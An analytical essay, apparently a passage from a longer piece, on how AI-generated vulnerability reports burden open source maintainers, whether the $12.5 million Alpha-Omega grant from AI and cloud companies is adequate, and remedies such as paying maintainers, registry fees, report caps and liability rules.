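Holterhoff (2026), in *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill*, writes that a security report costs pennies to generate but takes an expert's time to check. An AI company can earn money from generating reports without paying for the checking. Holterhoff works for the research firm RedMonk, whose clients include Google and GitHub/Microsoft, so she had some reason to be lenient toward them.

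The donors' best reply is that people choose to send these reports and bounties reward them for it. The flaws in valid reports also existed before any AI model found them. How far these points excuse the donors depends on how maintainers spend their time, which the workload model can roughly estimate. The table assumes that each report takes four hours to triage, each flaw takes eight hours to fix, and a quarter of valid reports are duplicates, as at Samba.

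| Valid share of reports | Hours spent on invalid reports | Hours spent on duplicates | Hours spent on distinct real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 1% | 10% |
| 15% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| 50% | 29% | 7% | 64% |

The argument that the flaws already existed applies only to the last column. At 15%, about curl's rate in spring 2026, that is little more than a quarter of the work. The argument becomes much stronger as reports improve, and at 50% it applies to nearly two thirds of the work.

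The people who send invalid reports deserve most of the blame for them, because they could have checked their findings and didn't. The AI developers share some of it because they sell tools that can present a wrong guess as a confirmed vulnerability, and Stenberg thinks their marketing has encouraged people to trust the results.

Bounties explain less of the volume of vulnerability reports than they seem to. Screenly, a company that runs a vulnerability reporting programme, received 331 reports in under six months and confirmed 39 of them. At four hours per report, that is about 34 hours of triage for each confirmed flaw. Its co-founder Viktor Petersson told Holterhoff that Screenly decided to keep the programme because it was in effect a free, continuous security test. A company can knowingly accept the triage work in exchange for the testing, but volunteers who offer no reward also receive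 reports, and curl received more reports after it stopped paying bounties.

The donors' argument leaves out that AI makes even real flaws more urgent to fix, because anyone with a good model can now find flaws that only a few experts could find before. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites an Anthropic report that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working attacks, each within hours and for about $2,000. The maintainers would have had to fix these flaws eventually, but models like this give them much less time.

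One answer is that somebody would have built such models anyway. Rusackas points out in *Project Glasswing and the ASF* that several large companies and many startups already have the capability, so open source projects cannot avoid it by refusing to take part. This is a good reason for projects to prepare, but it is a weaker defence of the donors, because they include several of the leading developers and each could say that the others would have gone ahead without it.

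Some of the flaws are also new. Holterhoff cites researchers at Georgia Tech who traced more CVEs to AI coding tools in March 2026 than in all of 2025. Several of the donors sell such tools. Old flaws also don't explain the time maintainers spend on duplicate reports, since they need only one report of each flaw. In the table, though, duplicates never take up more than 7% of the hours.

### When a donor sends the reports itself

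Anthropic files thousands of reports itself, so it can't argue that other people file them. In the months after the grant, Anthropic described using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open source projects that support much of the internet and "much of our own infrastructure". The Atlantic Council commentary argues that companies like Anthropic are "unleashing this flood" and must do more to help with it.

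By November 2, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings. If each took one to four hours to triage, that would be roughly 5,000 to 20,000 hours of work. At $400 an hour, the rate implied by OpenSSL's audit, the work would be worth $2 million to $8 million. Anthropic probably contributed $2.5 million to the March grant. The comparison is rough because many maintainers are unpaid and none would normally earn that rate for this work. Maintainers also benefited from the findings, which revealed at least 629 flaws that they have since fixed.

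Anthropic's reports went to about 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each over several months. OpenSSL was receiving around 70 messages a month in the summer. Some projects will have received far more than average, but the company's own scanning cannot explain most of the load on the busiest teams. Outsiders' use of models from Anthropic and other companies to search the same code probably matters more.

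Nobody has published how many reports come from each model, so the blame can't be divided precisely. The donors' roles also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI develop models, while AWS also sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service, and GitHub hosts many of the projects. It's FOSS wrote that the firms "helped create" the problem, which is a fair description of the group. heise's version is less accurate because it mainly describes newcomers using coding tools to propose changes to a project. Reviewing those changes is also a burden, but a different one from triaging vulnerability reports.

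### Eleven minutes of capital spending

The donors could easily have paid more. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned up to about $595 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Most companies use this term for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the comparison with the grant is:

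$12.5 million ÷ $595 billion × 525,600 ≈ 11 minutes

This slightly overstates the three companies' contribution, because Anthropic and OpenAI also gave money. If the five corporate groups paid equal shares, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together gave $7.5 million, which is less than they plan to spend in seven minutes.

The comparison shows that the companies could have afforded more than $12.5 million, but not how much would have been enough. A grant ten times larger would still have been less than two hours of the same spending, and critics could have mocked it in the same way. The companies also expect data centres to earn money, so their capital budgets don't measure what they can afford to give away every year. Alpha-Omega, which has no full-time staff, might not have been able to spend $125 million well.

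The grant is small compared with what open source projects need. Michael Winser's figure for package registries alone is $100 million a year, and spending at that rate would use up the grant in about six and a half weeks. The three largest donors could cover that $100 million with less than an hour and a half of their capital spending.

Kroah-Hartman said in IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) that the core Linux team could handle its workload, but that the 500 most widely used open source projects, which usually have one to five developers, could use help. Split equally among them, the grant would give each project $25,000, enough for about 62 hours of a specialist's time at OpenSSL's rate. For a project with one overworked maintainer, that could clear a modest backlog once, but it would not pay for someone to handle next year's reports.

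His best-known comment on the grant is that "grant funding alone" will not solve the problem. Critics have cited it against the donors, but he went on to say that the OpenSSF had the resources to support projects that would help maintainers with triage. Read in full, the remark is an argument for pairing money with an organisation that can use it. He did not say that a larger grant would have been enough, and Winser told the OpenSSF podcast that even $1 billion would not cover all the security work that open source needs.

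The March grant equals about 4% of the Linux Foundation's 2024 income of about $292 million, but more than five times the Apache Software Foundation's income that year, about $2.4 million. The income figures come from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), as reported by Zorz. Much of the Linux Foundation's income is presumably meant for particular projects, so it could not necessarily have paid for the work itself.

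The donors can reasonably say that other companies also owe something to open source. Firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, according to a Harvard Business School estimate cited in the ACM paper. Most users pay nothing, and thousands of banks, shops and manufacturers benefit from the same repairs. This weakens the claim that the donors should pay for everything, but it doesn't excuse them from paying more than others, because they have more money than nearly anyone else and some of them build the tools that increased the workload.

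Since March, all five groups have also become founding members of Akrites, the Linux Foundation's clearinghouse, and are supposed to lend it engineers as well as pay fees. Engineers are harder to find than money, so this could eventually help maintainers more than the grant. But critics are right that $12.5 million is too little for the targets of 10,000 projects and 100,000 maintainers.

### What the donors get in return

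Each of these companies would have a reason to pay even if it had never made an AI model. IT Brew notes that Google's Android runs on Linux, OpenAI uses Kubernetes to run its large models, and Amazon rents out Linux systems to its cloud customers. A serious flaw in one of these components could cost a donor far more than its share of the grant. The payment therefore resembles upkeep of shared infrastructure more than charity. That is not a criticism in itself, because companies that depend on the software have a reason to keep paying for it.

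The commercial benefits deserve more suspicion. AWS, Google and GitHub promoted their own AI tools in their posts about the grant. Anthropic announced its $35 million in credits for open source alongside an upgrade to Claude Security, whose enterprise customers pay for scans by the amount of text the model processes. The Atlantic Council commentary warns AI companies against using flaws they find in open source to win business customers. Publishing large counts of these flaws can help win such customers, whatever else it achieves.

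Credits are especially convenient for a company that sells AI to give. They probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduce recipients to its product. Anthropic has promised up to $135 million in credits through Project Glasswing and its August fund, about 34 times the $4 million in cash it has given to open source organisations under Glasswing. Credits may also be exactly what a project with enough reviewers wants.

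The March grant is more flexible, because Alpha-Omega can spend it on any kind of security work. Nothing Alpha-Omega has published appears to require recipients to use a donor's products. Its posts from late September to early November 2026 cover security audits of Mbed TLS, vLLM and Erlang's Hex registry. They also cover a safer way to publish to Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, and a new engineer for Rust's supply chain. None of this work depends on buying a particular AI model, though earlier funding may have paid for some of it. Companies that run AI models do benefit directly from a safer vLLM.

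The grant's goals are tied more loosely to the donors' interests. Alpha-Omega's two numerical targets count projects that use advanced AI security tools and maintainers who learn about them, although its March post said it would not judge success by "how much AI we introduce into open source". Any company that sells such tools gains from this, even if no grant names it. Alpha-Omega could reduce the conflict by adding a target for repaired flaws or shorter repair times.

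Some recipients already rely on donated AI. Drupal's team uses tools from Anthropic, and FreeBSD's engineers have free access to models for six months. A team that builds its methods around one company's model may have to pay for it or redo much of the work when free access ends.

Asked about this danger, known as lock-in, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation said it was "always a risk" but not as bad as some feared, according to an opinion piece in The Register quoted on the link-sharing site BSD Cafe. He pointed to the Open Source Cyber Reasoning System, which gives developers a standard way to build and run bug-finding systems based on language models. A shared framework makes switching easier, although prompts and tests written around one model's behavior may still need revising.

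opub's *Mythos found the bugs. Who pays for the fixes?* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for launching its newest models in June at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. A search that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would have cost $150 with the new models and $75 with Opus 4.8. However, the same search cost $375 with Mythos Preview, so the price of the most capable model had fallen. Maintainers who need the best model still cannot know what it will cost next year.

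Access to AI models and security fixes is also becoming more conditional. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, argues that the commercial responses to AI bug-finding aim to protect more people by narrowing access. Companies limit some models to verified users and may reserve fixes for subscribers or members, as IBM does with Lightwell. The March grant doesn't restrict fixes this way, because projects publish them for everyone.

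### Who chooses where the money goes

Anthropic and OpenAI, the donors most often accused of causing the flood of reports, have no one on Alpha-Omega's leadership team. A seat there would have been their most direct way to make sure the grant promoted their models.

Microsoft, AWS and Google employ most of the team and can influence the choice of projects, but they compete with one another. Microsoft and AWS employees would have little reason to approve a grant that committed a language community to Google's Gemini. Their rivalry is less of a safeguard when all three want the same thing, such as wider use of AI or better security in components that cloud services depend on. A project that matters to small charities but not to cloud companies could miss out on funding even if everyone acted in good faith.

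Recipients' public reports can't reveal this because they don't show who was turned away. Alpha-Omega could let outsiders check with very little effort by publishing a short reason for each decision and recording when someone steps aside because of an employer's interest.

Independence is a larger worry when one donor provides much of an organisation's income. Anthropic's $1.5 million gift to Apache equals more than 60% of Apache's 2024 income. Rusackas, who writes for the data company Preset, reports that some Apache community members feared Anthropic was using the foundation's trusted name to make a commercial project look credible. Others worried that volunteers would be left with thousands of findings they had never asked for. He shares some of these concerns but thinks the gift sets a useful precedent, because by making it Anthropic acknowledges that companies profiting from open source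 have an obligation to invest in it.

Scoop's *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge*, an opinion piece from April, goes further and objects that the companies creating the danger are also taking charge of the defence. The objection fits Glasswing, where Anthropic decides who can use the model, much better than it fits the March grant. There is no sign that the donors control Alpha-Omega's grants in order to sell products. The evidence supports a more modest criticism, that companies with an interest in the outcome make decisions outsiders cannot review.

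### Paying maintainers directly

Holterhoff mainly complains that the current system rewards people for finding flaws but not for fixing them. One remedy is to pay the people who fix them. Tidelift, which pays maintainers to follow agreed security practices, found in a 2024 survey that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to do critical security and maintenance work. Tidelift has an interest in this result because it sells the arrangement to companies, and well-run projects may find it easier to get paid. The survey therefore doesn't prove that pay made the difference, though pay probably has some effect.

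Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has tried this on a larger scale. It has invested over €23 million in more than 60 projects since 2022, or very roughly €380,000 per project. One of its programmes pays engineers to clean up a project's older code before opening a bug bounty, and also pays maintainers who fix the reported flaws. Research by Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University influenced this design. He found that a bounty can make an under-maintained project less secure by attracting attention and costs that it cannot handle.

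A 2025 feasibility study proposes a similar fund for all of Europe with at least €350 million, around thirty times the March grant. Public funding would depend less on AI companies' goodwill, but governments have their own priorities and can also cut budgets.

Winser sees a limit to this approach. Many maintainers work on their projects at night and on weekends, and he argues that nobody can buy more of that time. A maintainer may also be an expert in file compression but know little about security. These are good reasons to send in a security engineer, as Alpha-Omega does, but they don't rule out direct pay. Some maintainers could use the money to work fewer hours elsewhere, and others could hire help. Paying them would help most at projects like Netty, where the main bottleneck is maintainers' time to fix flaws.

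### Charging heavy users

Registries have a different problem, which a fee might solve. The cost of writing open source code is shared among more people as more use it, but a registry's costs rise with use, because more packages and downloads require more storage and more checks for malicious code. Winser proposes that each large company pay $10,000 a year. About 10,000 companies would have to pay to raise $100 million, and the five donor groups would together owe $50,000 a year.

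The fee is tiny for a company with over $1 billion in revenue, so the obstacle is getting companies to pay for something they have always had for free. Alpha-Omega links to coverage of a more direct idea, which is to make "hogs pay for every download". Winser doubts that downloads are a good basis for charging, because a company can download a package once, store its own copy, and still depend on the registry's security checks. Donated computing from AWS and others also hides how much the service costs.

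A flat yearly fee seems better because it would give registries a steadier income than grants and spread the cost far beyond the AI companies. But it would not pay anyone to triage reports at curl or OpenSSL unless the registries passed some of the money on.

### Limiting reports and making companies liable

The Atlantic Council commentary asks AI companies for restraint and transparency. By June, Anthropic had revealed details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its dashboard. The commentary argues that the company could publish combined figures on costs, types of flaws and dealings with maintainers without exposing any unfixed flaw. Those figures would also help determine how much of the workload the donors are responsible for.

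Companies could show restraint by capping how many reports they send a project at once. For instance, a company might send ten and wait until the maintainers had dealt with some before sending more, with an exception for critical flaws. This would protect small teams from sudden surges, but attackers might find the unreported flaws in the meantime. A cap would also bind only the companies that agreed to it. The many individuals who send reports would continue, so a cap would most help projects that large scanning programmes have singled out.

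Others would restrict the models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do to some extent. According to the ACM paper, this is unlikely to work for long because general-purpose models keep improving. Restrictions may still help for a while, but they would have prevented few of the 2025 reports, which people produced with ordinary chatbots.

Liability could fall on the companies that sell software or on those that make AI models. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes the first approach. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide yearly revenue for breaking the law. A company facing such a fine has a stronger reason to fund repairs in the open source components it uses.

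Holterhoff worries that the law also forces companies to keep open the kind of reporting channel that AI is flooding, and that some companies will try to look compliant instead of becoming safer. Companies might also pressure volunteers for faster fixes without paying for them. The law will help maintainers only if companies respond with money or staff.

Making an AI company liable for its users' false reports would be much harder. A maintainer would have to prove which model had written the report and that the fault lay with the model rather than the person who submitted the report unchecked. The loss from any one report might be four hours of unpaid time, too little to justify a lawsuit. A fee on AI companies, paid into a public fund, would avoid these problems, though it would charge careful developers along with careless ones.

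### Tools that maintainers control

None of these remedies would stop people from scanning open source code, which is the best argument for Alpha-Omega's plan to give maintainers their own AI tools. Kroah-Hartman told IT Brew that he would like the money to support bug-fixing tools that run on developers' own machines. Local tools would also make maintainers less dependent on AI companies and keep unfixed flaws private from those companies.

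Experience at large organisations suggests that a project needs more than the model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort, according to opub. Mozilla had built its own system around the model to run many searches at once, remove duplicates and follow each bug through to a release. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, reported that simply pointing a general coding agent at a project did not give useful coverage.

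A project with one to five developers lacks the staff and time to build a system like Mozilla's, so paying for a shared one would be a good use of a limited grant. Each project would still need someone to review the repairs, and that person would have to be paid after the $12.5 million is spent.
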